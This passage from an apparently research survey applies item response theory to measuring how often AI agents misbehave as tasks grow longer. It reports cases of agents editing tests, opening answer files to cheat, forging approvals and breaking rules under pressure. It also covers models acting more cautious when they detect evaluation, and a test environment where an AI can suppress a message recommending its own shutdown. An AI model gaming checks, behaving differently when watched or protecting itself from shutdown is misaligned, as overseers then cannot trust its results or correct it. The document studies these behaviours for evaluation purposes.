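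### What a fitted scale can detect

IRT can also show when a model's answers don't fit its estimated position. In the earlier example, an agent that edits the tests but respects the missing approval gets the same Rasch estimate as one that does the reverse. But the first agent's pattern is less probable (13% instead of 36%) because it failed the easier item and passed the harder one. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a whole pattern of answers is.

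Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit to look for models that change their behavior during a test. They told models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. In some runs, this applied only to one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, person-fit caught 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger. It caught only 35% of the runs with extra caution on every item, because a model that is more cautious on everything has an ordinary pattern of answers and looks like a safer model. Catching those runs required an earlier estimate of the same model's position, and comparing against it flagged 84% of them.

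The curves also show which items are worth running. Under the 2PL, the information that one response provides about θ is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

This is largest when P is 50%, so an item is most useful when the outcome is hardest to predict. The researchers chose each item based on the model's answers so far and needed about ten items to estimate scores on several benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

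By this formula, ordinary tasks give little information about an agent's propensity to misbehave. If items have a discrimination of 1 and an agent misbehaves on 1.8% of the ordinary ones, each response to an ordinary item carries about a fourteenth as much information as a response to a more tempting item on which it misbehaves half the time. A hundred runs on ordinary items would give θ a standard error of about 0.75, compared with 0.2 for the tempting items, and it would take about 1,400 ordinary runs to match that precision. Tempting items therefore need far fewer runs to measure propensity, provided that they measure the same trait as the ordinary ones.

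### What a propensity is

Fitting a curve doesn't establish what θ is. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. To measure its fragility, we vary the force and see how much it takes to break the glass.

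On this account, a capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, and a propensity is one that varies with incentives. An evaluator would measure arithmetic ability by varying the number of digits or steps, and a propensity to give harmful advice by varying how well the user justifies the request or whether there are signs that the model is being watched. In both cases, the evaluator has to choose and measure these features before running the test.

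Most uses of IRT in AI do the reverse and infer an item's difficulty from how many models fail it. Voudouris and colleagues call this circular, because it defines difficulty as whatever models fail at. Two items can have the same b for different reasons, so knowing b isn't enough to write another item like them. Konstantinos Voudouris is also a senior author of the eight-benchmark study, which infers difficulty in this way. The two positions are compatible if we read the three factors as a description of existing tests and not as a measurement of three dispositions. Some versions of IRT tie difficulty to known features of the item, such as task complexity.

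Voudouris and colleagues also object that the estimates change with the set of systems tested, although a system's disposition can't depend on which others took the test. Some of this change affects only the origin and unit of the scale, and shared items can correct it. But if the items measure several traits, testing a different set of systems can also change which items appear hardest, and rescaling can't correct that.

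For agents, demands and incentives are hard to separate. Cutting the number of guesses in Wordle increases the demands, because the game becomes harder to win honestly, but it also increases the incentive to cheat by opening the answer file. An experimenter who sees more cheating on harder tasks has probably changed both. Lee and colleagues came closer to isolating the incentive by keeping the office tasks the same and varying only how hard the software pushed the agent to finish.

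### The ideal band

Voudouris and colleagues point out that too much of a propensity, such as honesty, can be unsafe for some tasks, just as too little can. A curve that only rises can't represent this. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) replace it with a hill-shaped curve in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. Each item has an ideal band, from a lower bound b_L to an upper bound b_U, and an agent is likely to succeed if its level of the propensity falls within that band.

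One of their items offers a choice between a red car that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9, and a yellow one that gets 21.2, which is the right choice. The item's band runs from −2 to +2 on a scale from −3 (extreme preference for blue) to +3 (extreme preference for red), so only an extreme preference for either color should lead to a mistake.

The model multiplies two logistic curves, one that rises at the lower bound and one that falls at the upper bound:

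P = A × σ( a′(θ − b_L) ) × σ( a′(b_U − θ) )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The factor A and the adjusted slope a′ correct a problem with the simple product. For a band from −1 to +1 with a slope of 1, the product would give an agent in the exact middle only a 53% chance of success, and a narrower band would give it even less. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the slopes steeper for narrow bands and divide by the height of the peak. The chance of success is then 100% at the midpoint and close to 50% at each bound.

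If the upper bound moves off to infinity, the falling curve becomes 1 everywhere, the extra steepness disappears, and the 2PL remains, with b_L as the difficulty. These are the resulting chances of success when a is 1:

| Agent's level θ | Band from −1 to +1 | Lower bound of −1, no upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7% | 27% |
| −1 | 57% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 73% |
| 1 | 57% | 88% |
| 2 | 7% | 95% |

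An item needs both bounds because its midpoint alone can't show whether the propensity affects success. The midpoint is 0 both when only a perfectly neutral agent can succeed and when any agent can succeed, whatever its preference.

The 100% peak means that an agent with exactly the right amount of caution never misbehaves. This is a strong assumption, because such an agent could still misread a path and delete the wrong folder. An analyst could lower the peak, but would then have to estimate how often failures have causes other than too much or too little caution.

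### Testing the band model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). They wrote a seven-level rubric for each, from −3 to +3, and GPT-4.1 used the rubrics to assign every item a band. An item's position therefore doesn't depend on which models fail it, which avoids the circularity that Voudouris and colleagues criticize.

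The researchers made the items easy so that ability wouldn't affect the results. In one, a scientist can take a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. Almost any model can work out that the guaranteed $500 is best, so one that picks the gamble is probably risk-seeking. No one should prefer the $400 to the $500, so including it helps detect random guessing.

The researchers then tried to shift each propensity by instructing 12 language models to adopt each of the seven levels, and estimated θ from the answers. The correlation between the requested and estimated levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was the exception, with only four of the 12 models reaching 0.9, and one Nemotron model hardly responded to the instructions (a correlation of 0.12).

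These results show that the method can recover a tendency induced by a prompt, but they are weaker evidence that models have stable propensities of their own. The prompt for strong risk aversion was an instruction to take the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than double the expected value. A model that follows this instruction will produce answers that fit the scale whether or not it has any lasting attitude to risk.

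In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the bands help predict results on ordinary questions. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, using ratings of how much each question required each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. They then added each question's propensity bands and measured how much the program's AUROC improved. AUROC is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5.

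The questions came from six existing benchmarks, including the LSAT, the SAT and a civil service exam. They were not designed with propensities in mind.

| Test questions | Average change in AUROC | p-value | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same benchmarks as the training questions | +0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |
| From a benchmark left out of training | +0.0190 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |

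The bands made no clear difference on familiar benchmarks but helped on unfamiliar ones. The program may be able to learn a familiar benchmark's quirks from the ability ratings alone, but need more general information when those quirks change. The gain is small, equivalent to ranking about two more pairs correctly in every hundred. The p-value may also be too low, because it was calculated as if the 12 models were independent, although they come from only four families and answered the same questions.

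The program gained information about the questions, not the estimated θ of each model. The result therefore supports the bands more directly than it supports the idea that a propensity measured on one test carries over to another. The outcome was also a right or wrong answer on an exam, which is very different from an agent's conduct. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long agent tasks but leave that to future work.

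An October 2026 follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to many more traits but not to agents. It provides rubrics and 8,376 items for 28 propensities, including conscientiousness, competitiveness and the need for power. One language model wrote the items to fit chosen bands, and another assigned bands without seeing the intended ones. The assigned band matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of items, and both bounds were within one level for 83.2%. Romero and colleagues note that this checks only whether the rubrics and items are consistent with each other, because there is no correct band to compare them with.

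Every intended band extends to one end of the scale, so no item was designed to detect both too much and too little of a propensity. Each item is in effect an ordinary 2PL item, and half of them slope in the opposite direction from the rest. Such items are enough to locate a model on the scale, as the refusal benchmarks also show, but this much larger collection can't be used to test whether the hill-shaped curve is right.

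The items are also short written scenarios with a list of options, a format that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue can't show how an agent would behave in deployment. An agent version would need real tasks with bands, so someone would have to judge, for example, how much risk aversion is right for a job that involves deleting old backups.

### Choosing a curve for misbehavior

Rule-breaking can be modeled with a curve in which the probability of compliance rises with the latent trait θ. If θ is an agent's tendency to obey stated rules and the outcome is whether it obeyed them, a higher θ should never make a violation more likely. An item's difficulty is then the strength of the temptation the agent faces, and an ordinary two-parameter logistic (2PL) model is adequate.

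The shape of an item's curve depends on what the evaluator counts as success as well as on the trait. If success means avoiding misbehavior, its probability should rise with caution, because an agent that never acts will never delete the wrong file. If success means finishing the job without misbehavior, an agent can fail by deleting files without asking or by stopping to ask about every file, so the item needs a model in which success is most likely within a middle band of caution.

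Persistence also needs both a lower and an upper bound, but different tasks may set them. A long repair that takes many attempts requires a lot of persistence, while in Lee and colleagues' office tasks, which an agent can't complete without breaking a rule, the agent should stop and report the problem.

Suppose the repair has a lower bound of 1 and no upper bound, the office task has an upper bound of −1 and no lower bound, and both slopes are 1. An agent with a persistence of 0 has a 27% chance of success on each task. An agent with a persistence of 3 succeeds on 88% of repairs but only 2% of office tasks. At any level of persistence, an agent's chance of success is 27% or lower on at least one of the two tasks.

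A good agent would keep trying on the repair and stop on the office task. A single value of θ cannot describe both behaviors, so the model needs at least one more trait, such as the ability to tell a hard task from a forbidden one. An evaluator who tested only repairs would rate the most persistent agent as the best, and would not learn what that agent does when it can finish only by breaking a rule.

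## Putting task complexity and safety propensity on one scale

In basic item response models, each task has its own difficulty, which analysts can estimate only after agents have attempted the task. Explanatory item response models predict difficulty from properties of the task. If those properties include length, analysts can express a task's length and an agent's safety in the same units. This works only if making a task longer raises the risk by the same amount for every agent, and there is very little evidence on whether it does.

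*The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces the approach from Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973 to a general framework that Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson published in 2004. Fischer's model is

b_i = β₁x_i1 + β₂x_i2 + …

Here b_i is the difficulty of item i, each x is a property of the item, and each β is the amount that property adds. Suppose that in an addition test, every carried digit adds 0.4 to a problem's difficulty and every extra number adds 0.7. A problem with two carries and one extra number is then 1.5 units harder than the simplest problem, and we know this before any student tries it. This is why Voudouris and colleagues, who criticize most uses of IRT in AI, grant that Fischer's model can generalize to tasks too hard or too dangerous to test.

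The model has an obvious weakness, which is that two items with the same properties must be equally difficult. *Bayesian item response models for citizen science ecological data* (2020) applies it to volunteers who identify species in photographs, and builds the difficulty of each photograph from its camera site and its species. The result shows which sites and species cause mistakes, but a blurred photograph gets the same difficulty as a sharp one from the same site. Experts usually choose the properties, and as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out, the explanation is only as complete as their list. Many later models therefore add an error term, ε_i, for whatever the listed properties miss:

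b_i = β₀ + β₁x_i1 + β₂x_i2 + … + ε_i

The error term is large for agent tasks. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks using only information available before any run. Their best predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the difficulties estimated from agents' results, and 0.23 on benchmarks left out of the fit. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still had a 71.5% chance of scoring a random success above a random failure, because it accounted for which agents were stronger. A model of misbehavior could likewise get a misleadingly good score by accounting only for which agents misbehave most.

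Prediction errors can help identify unusual tasks. Krsteski and Meyer suggest that a task much harder than predicted may be impossible or have a faulty grader, and that one much easier than predicted may be familiar to the agents. By the same logic, a task with far more cheating than expected for its length probably has something easy to exploit.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

Nguyen and Fithian fitted an explanatory model to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, using human time as the main property:

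log( P / (1 − P) ) = α_j − β × b_i

b_i = f(log₂ T_i) + ξ_F(i) + ε_i

P is the chance that AI j succeeds on task i, α_j is the AI's ability, and β is the same for every AI. T_i is the time task i takes a human, and f is a smooth function that never decreases. METR's tasks come in 79 families of related tasks, so the model has one error term for the family, ξ_F(i), and another for the individual task, ε_i. The size of either error can vary with task length.

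The curve f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so multiplying the time by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours adds much more difficulty than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. On tasks of any length, an AI with a 15-minute time horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon.

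To check whether the bend was worth modeling, Nguyen and Fithian left out whole families of tasks and predicted the results on them. Their model beat a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It estimates difficulty with a two-parameter model and finds that a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in METR's tasks. Each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26. But a line can fit well across tasks that range from seconds to many hours and still be wrong between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also find that human time predicts difficulty well overall. Their rescaled ability estimates, α_j, match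 METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), better than their own time horizons do. So METR's straight line seems to rank and space the AIs well, and its main error is in converting ability to minutes within the flat stretch.

### One scale for length and safety

The counterpart for misbehavior is

log( P / (1 − P) ) = d − s

P is now the chance that a run contains misbehavior, s is the agent's safety, and d is how hard it is to behave safely on the task. This is the Rasch model with new letters, turned around to predict misbehavior instead of safe behavior. To make it explanatory, suppose that difficulty depends on n, the number of steps the task requires:

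d = −1 + 0.5 × log₂ n

Each doubling of task length then adds 0.5 to d. These numbers are made up, and so are two agents, P with a safety of 4 and Q with a safety of 3.

| Required steps | Difficulty d | Agent P misbehaves | Agent Q misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 64 | 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 256 | 3 | 26.9% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 50% | 73.1% |

Agent P misbehaves at the same rate on 64-step tasks as Agent Q does on 16-step tasks, and their rates also match at any other lengths where P's tasks are four times as long as Q's. Safety and length share a scale in the sense that one unit of safety offsets two doublings of length. Saying that P is one unit safer than Q is therefore the same as saying that P can do tasks four times as long at the same risk.

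An evaluator could therefore report safety as the number of steps at which an agent misbehaves in half its runs, which is the misbehavior equivalent of METR's time horizon. That number is 1,024 for Agent P and 256 for Agent Q. Few users would accept a 50% rate, but in this model the choice of rate doesn't affect the comparison, because P reaches any given rate at four times as many steps as Q.

A model of real tasks must also include the error term, which changes the average rates. If ε has a standard deviation of 1.5, Agent P misbehaves in 9.7% of runs on 16-step tasks instead of 4.7%, because unusually risky tasks raise the average more than unusually safe ones lower it. On 256-step tasks, the average is 33% instead of 27%. An analyst who fitted a line to these averages would conclude that each doubling of task length adds only 0.38 to the log odds, although it adds 0.5 on any given task.

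The function d also doesn't have to be a straight line. It has a flat stretch for success when plotted against human time, and it could have one for safety when plotted against step count. For example, if going from 50 to 200 steps mostly adds files to read, an agent that can safely handle 50 steps would be almost as safe as one that can safely handle 200.

### Agents with different slopes

Now suppose that length affects Agent P more than it affects Agent Q. Agent P's safety is still 4, but for this agent

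d = −2.2 + 0.8 × log₂ n

Agent P's misbehavior rate is 4.7% at 16 steps. At 256 steps it is 55%, higher than Agent Q's 50%. The two curves cross at about 161 steps, so Agent P is safer only on tasks shorter than that.

A single safety number can't describe both agents, because which one can be given longer tasks depends on how much misbehavior the user accepts. A user who accepts misbehavior in 10% of runs could give Agent P tasks of up to 32 steps and Agent Q tasks of up to 12. A user who accepts it in 50% of runs could give Agent P up to 215 steps and Agent Q up to 256. We would have to report each agent's safety at a stated task length, or report both its level and its slope.

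To test whether slopes are equal, researchers can have every agent attempt the same tasks and fit two models:

Shared slope: log( P / (1 − P) ) = a_j + β × log₂ n_i + ε_i

Separate slopes: log( P / (1 − P) ) = a_j + β_j × log₂ n_i + ε_i

Here a_j is the level for agent j. The model with separate slopes always fits at least as well, so researchers need to test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The likelihood-ratio test doubles the difference between the two log-likelihoods and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each agent beyond the first. With two agents, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Researchers can also check which model better predicts results on tasks left out of the fit, as Nguyen and Fithian did.

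Researchers testing agents P and Q at 16 and 256 steps would need about 220 runs of each agent at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between slopes of 0.8 and 0.5, even if every run used a different task. More than half of the uncertainty comes from Agent P's 16-step runs, where misbehavior is rarest, so extra runs there would reduce it most. With fewer runs, failing to detect a difference would be weak evidence that the slopes are equal.

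A shared slope works well for capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that, by 11 of 12 measures, it predicted success on left-out tasks better than separate slopes did, in line with an earlier analysis for METR. Any differences between the AIs' slopes were too small to be worth estimating from METR's data. The slopes may still differ, because a model with 25 fewer parameters can predict better just by being less sensitive to noise.

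The closest results on safety concern item discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates safer models from less safe ones, rather than how task properties affect each agent. For all eight of their benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used likelihood-ratio tests to reject the hypothesis that items discriminate equally, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also lets discrimination vary, for the same reason. In the two-parameter IRT model, the safer of two AI models is safer on every item, so unequal discrimination doesn't reverse their ranking. Rankings can reverse when a property of the task, such as its length, affects some agents more than others.

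The same test works for properties other than length, including the scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, model a coding agent's ability as the sum of one number for the language model and one for the scaffold, so a given scaffold adds the same amount to every model's ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses the term "doubly explanatory" for statistical models that explain both the items and the test-takers in this way. For safety, the equivalent would be a scaffold that adds the same amount to every model's log odds of misbehavior.

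The persistence experiment by Lee and colleagues allows a rough check of whether pressure affects every model equally. Pressure to finish the office tasks raised the log odds of a violation by 1.4, 1.7 and 0.8 for the three open-weight models. With 48 runs in each condition, the differences among those increases could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Luna's results are harder to reconcile with an equal effect. Luna broke a rule in 27.1% of runs under pressure, so if pressure had the open-weight models' average effect of 1.3, it should have had four or five violations in its 48 runs without pressure. It had none, which would happen about 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because it ignores the uncertainty in the other rates and the runs share only three tasks. But the result suggests that pressure may not raise the log odds of a violation by the same amount for every model.

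### The slope that exposure alone produces

The logistic model has a drawback for misbehavior. If an agent has a constant chance h of misbehaving at every step, the resulting curve isn't a straight line on the log-odds scale. Each doubling of length adds about 0.69 to the log odds while misbehavior is rare, but the slope is about 0.96 per doubling where the rate is 50%. A transformation called the complementary log-log link makes the line straight. Starting from the baseline formula,

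1 − P = (1 − h)^n

−log(1 − P) = n × (−log(1 − h))

log( −log(1 − P) ) = log n + log( −log(1 − h) )

The last term doesn't depend on n, so exposure alone gives a slope of exactly 1 against the natural logarithm of the number of steps. If we call that term −s and allow other slopes, the model becomes

log( −log(1 − P) ) = c × log n − s

When c is 1, each additional unit of safety divides the risk per step by about 2.7, which offsets making the task about 2.7 times as long. The slope c is also the shape parameter k of the Weibull curve, so it has the same limits as k when used as evidence about what happens within a run.

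In the earlier example, an agent misbehaves in 2% of its 20-step runs. If it misbehaves in 18% of its 200-step runs, the slope is 1. A rate of 12% on the 200-step runs gives a slope of 0.80, and a rate of 30% gives 1.25.

The new scale also changes the comparison between agents P and Q. Agent P, which had the steeper line, saw its misbehavior rate rise from 4.7% at 16 steps to 55% at 256. A constant risk per step would have raised it to 54%, so its slope on the new scale is 1.01. Agent P seemed to deteriorate on long tasks, but its risk per step stayed about the same. Agent Q's rate rose from 11.9% to 50%, whereas a constant risk per step would have raised it to 87%. It is Agent Q's behavior that needs explaining, because something made it less likely to misbehave per step on long tasks.

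Slopes that are equal on one scale can also be unequal on the other. When agents P and Q both followed the original line, their logistic slopes were identical, but their complementary log-log slopes from 16 to 256 steps were 0.67 and 0.61. The two scales nearly agree when rates are below about 10%, so the choice matters mainly for agents that misbehave often. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick whichever one makes the slopes look equal.

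A slope below 1 has several possible causes. Agents may become more careful on long tasks, long tasks may offer fewer opportunities to misbehave per step, or many runs may end early because the agent gets stuck. Differences between tasks can also lower the slope with no change in the agent's behavior. In the earlier example where one grader in ten was badly protected, the slope is 0.69 between 10 and 100 steps and 0.06 between 100 and 1,000. We would also expect a slope near 0 if every task, regardless of length, had exactly one opportunity to misbehave, such as a single approval the agent could forge.

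A slope above 1, like any rise faster than the baseline, means either that longer tasks have more or better openings per step or that agents become more willing to take them. Counting the openings can separate these explanations. With m opportunities in a task, the model is

log( −log(1 − P) ) = log m + γ × log n − s

The coefficient of log m is fixed at 1 because the expected number of misbehaviors is proportional to m when each opportunity carries the same risk. If length matters only because longer tasks have more opportunities, γ is 0. If γ is positive, then on longer tasks either agents are more likely to take a given opportunity or the opportunities are more tempting.

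### Adding a trait for capability

A weak agent may misbehave rarely because it never gets far enough to have the chance, so a single trait can mistake inability for safety. The simplest remedy is to split the model in two:

P(misbehaves) = P(reaches the opportunity) × P(takes it once there)

log odds of reaching the opportunity = c − r

log odds of taking it = d − s

From here on, c is the agent's capability, and r is how hard the opportunity is to reach. Researchers can estimate the two parts separately if they record whether each run reached the opportunity.

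Capability can also affect the decision itself, because an agent that is stuck has more reason to cheat. If b is how hard the task is to complete honestly, we can add a term for how far the task exceeds the agent's ability:

log odds of taking it = d − s + γ × (b − c)

In this formula, γ is the effect of struggling. Records of misbehavior alone can't separate the two traits, because s and c appear only in the combination s + γc. If γ is 0.5, an agent with safety 4 and capability 0 takes the same share of opportunities to misbehave on every task as one with safety 3 and capability 2. Training that raised an agent's capability by 2 would look like a one-unit gain in safety. That apparent gain could disappear on tasks where capability doesn't help, such as Lee and colleagues' office tasks.

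To separate the traits, researchers need to know how often each agent completes the same work honestly, for example on harmless versions of the risky tasks. They can estimate c and b from these completion rates. They also need tasks in which honest difficulty (b) and temptation (d) vary independently. If the harder tasks are also more tempting, either could explain a rise in misbehavior, and researchers cannot estimate γ.

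*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) uses part of this design. Its simulated workspaces separately vary whether an action complies with policy and whether the agent can carry it out. But because each action is either possible or impossible, the design can't show how misbehavior changes as honest work gets gradually harder. Roth and colleagues' games did get gradually harder, and a larger version of that experiment would provide much of what the two-trait model needs.

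Romero-Alvarado and colleagues combined capability and propensity to predict models' success on 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the text. Predictions based on ratings of the abilities each question required had an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69, depending on how cautious or overconfident the researchers had told the models to be. Adding a rating for how much overconfidence or excessive caution would hurt performance on each question raised these averages by about 0.02. This is modest evidence that capability and propensity each help predict success, though only for answering questions.

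### The closest fitted model

We found no published statistical model that relates agents' misbehavior to task length and puts agents and tasks on one scale. The closest is in *Propensity Inference* (2026), by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute. They tested 23 language models in 11 simulated environments, each of which gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of. In one, an AI assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI.

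The researchers varied 12 factors at random and independently of each other, including whether the AI had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether the instructions discouraged misaligned behavior. They then fitted a logistic regression to 628,653 samples:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = b_M,E + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Each F is the setting of one factor, and each c is the effect of that setting. When the researchers pooled language models and environments, they assumed that each factor had the same effect across all of them. But each combination of language model M and environment E has its own intercept b_M,E, for a total of 253 intercepts.

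A common scale would replace the separate b_M,E values with only 34 numbers, a safety value s_M for each language model and a difficulty d_E for each environment, with b_M,E = d_E − s_M. This would fail if one model behaved better than another in the email environment but worse in the spam filter. The researchers didn't need to assume that this never happens, because they wanted to measure the effects of the factors, not rank the models. But their data could show whether the 34 numbers are enough.

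None of the 12 factors is task length. The closest is "filler richness", whether the environment contains a lot of material unrelated to the misbehavior. More filler increased misbehavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's, and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. This pattern rules out a single safety number, because adding filler can change which of two models behaves better. However, filler isn't the same as extra work, and two settings are too few to show the shape of a curve.

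The levels of misbehavior in this study also mean less than the differences between conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in the first versions of their environments, so they changed the environments until some appeared. An estimate of d from these environments would therefore be much higher than one from ordinary work. They tested their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors to avoid favoring one factor by accident.

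The same method could test length directly. Researchers would make the number of required steps a thirteenth factor, assign it at random, and record how many opportunities to misbehave each version of the task contained. They could then estimate a slope for each model and compare the slopes.

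## Whether fitted curves predict failures on harder, unseen tasks

Suppose researchers measure how often an agent misbehaves on software repair tasks of 10 to 100 steps and fit a curve to the results. Using the curve to predict the rate on new 50-step repair tasks only requires filling gaps between measurements. Predicting the rate on 1,000-step tasks assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the measured range. Predicting it for a kind of work the agent has never tried, such as running a shop, assumes that each step carries about the same risk as in software repair. A curve can therefore be accurate on new 50-step repair tasks but inaccurate on much longer tasks or unfamiliar work.

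Most published tests of such predictions concern task success, and most stay within the range of lengths that the researchers had already measured.

### New tasks of familiar lengths

To compare their curved model with a straight line, Nguyen and Fithian split METR's task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from a fit to the other four.

Leaving out whole families is a fair test of how well the curve predicts new tasks, because tasks in one family can be near copies of each other. But the researchers didn't split the families by length. When they left out a ten-hour task, other tasks of about ten hours could remain in the data used to fit the curve. A test of extrapolation would fit the curve to, say, tasks under an hour and predict the results on tasks over four hours.

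Nguyen and Fithian don't claim that their curve extrapolates beyond METR's longest tasks, which take humans about 30 hours. They see no reason in advance for longer tasks to follow the same nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty. The curve could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become steeper.

### How the choice of curve takes over

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry compared about a dozen ways to fit success against task length. He also left out one task family at a time. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI predicted best, but several curves with quite different shapes came close, including the Weibull and a local regression that assumes no particular formula.

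These curves gave different horizons even though they predicted about equally well. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Estimates for most other models varied less, because Opus 4.6's horizon was closest to the upper end of the test's task lengths, where there were few tasks to constrain the curve.

Data at one end of a fitted curve can move the other end. In one experiment, Barry changed the records so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few real failures on very short tasks had made the fitted logistic curve shallower, because a steeper curve would predict almost no failures there. The shallower curve crossed 50% at a longer task length. In the same way, a few odd violations on 10-step tasks could change a forecast for 1,000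 steps.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty.

Moss instead extrapolated over time, to future AIs. He fitted four growth curves to METR's data, and all four described the past about equally well. He then estimated when an AI would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 125 years. The average forecast was July 2032 if ability grows steadily and December 2029 if growth accelerates. With a curve that levels off, AIs almost never reached that point.

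Moss also found that the 80% horizon depends on which tasks it covers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length but 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. METR's own figure was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold.

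That conclusion is disputed. METR's side replied that its curve is fitted to all the tasks at each length, so it already comes close to describing a random task. Moss withdrew his claim that METR's figure describes a task of average difficulty, but he still doubted that it describes a random one. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected Moss's were so short because Moss had included tasks whose human completion times were guesses, which makes difficulty look more varied than it is. A user deciding whether to trust an agent needs the rate for a random task, but competent analysts of nearly the same data disagree about it by a factor of ten or more.

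Curves for misbehavior would have the same problem. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs at each of four lengths and misbehaves in 12, 23, 54 and 99 of them. One analyst fits the complementary log-log model, in which the risk can grow with any power of the number of steps. A second analyst assumes that only some tasks offer an opening, and that the risk per step on those tasks is constant:

P = π × [1 − (1 − h)^n]

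Here π is the share of tasks with an opening, and h is the risk per step on those tasks. Each curve has two free parameters. The best fits have a slope of 0.93 for the first curve, and π = 30% and h = 0.4% for the second.

| Steps | Measured | Power curve | Curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
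| 1,000 | – | 59% | 29% |

Up to 100 steps, the two curves differ by at most about one run in a thousand, but at 1,000 steps one forecast is twice the other. The usual error bars don't include this uncertainty because they are calculated on the assumption that the chosen curve is the right one. The power curve's 95% interval at 1,000 steps runs from about 39% to 80%, which excludes the other curve's forecast.

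Telling these two curves apart would take something like a million runs of up to 100 steps, but only about 20 runs of 1,000 steps.

### New kinds of task

Even measurements of capability can fail to carry over from one kind of work to another. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent with a ten-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes in visual computer use.

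Krsteski and Meyer tested this kind of transfer by leaving out one whole benchmark at a time. For their predictor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a description of the task, its environment and the available actions, and writes out reasoning about the task. Smaller language models then read that reasoning. The predictor uses the small models' uncertainty about each next word (entropy), their disagreements, a numerical summary of the text's meaning (an embedding), and simple properties such as length. This takes about a twenty-fifth of the text processing needed to run agents on each task ten times.

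The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ordering.

| Inputs | New tasks from familiar benchmarks | Tasks from an unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Embedding | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Everything combined | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The embedding lost nearly all its value on unseen benchmarks, so it probably reflected the subject matter or style of the familiar ones. More flexible statistical models made the problem worse. In a separate comparison, a random forest, which can fit almost any pattern, did best on familiar benchmarks (0.48) and worst on unseen ones (0.13). Plain linear regression scored 0.45 and 0.30. Given two tasks from an unseen benchmark, linear regression picked the harder one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

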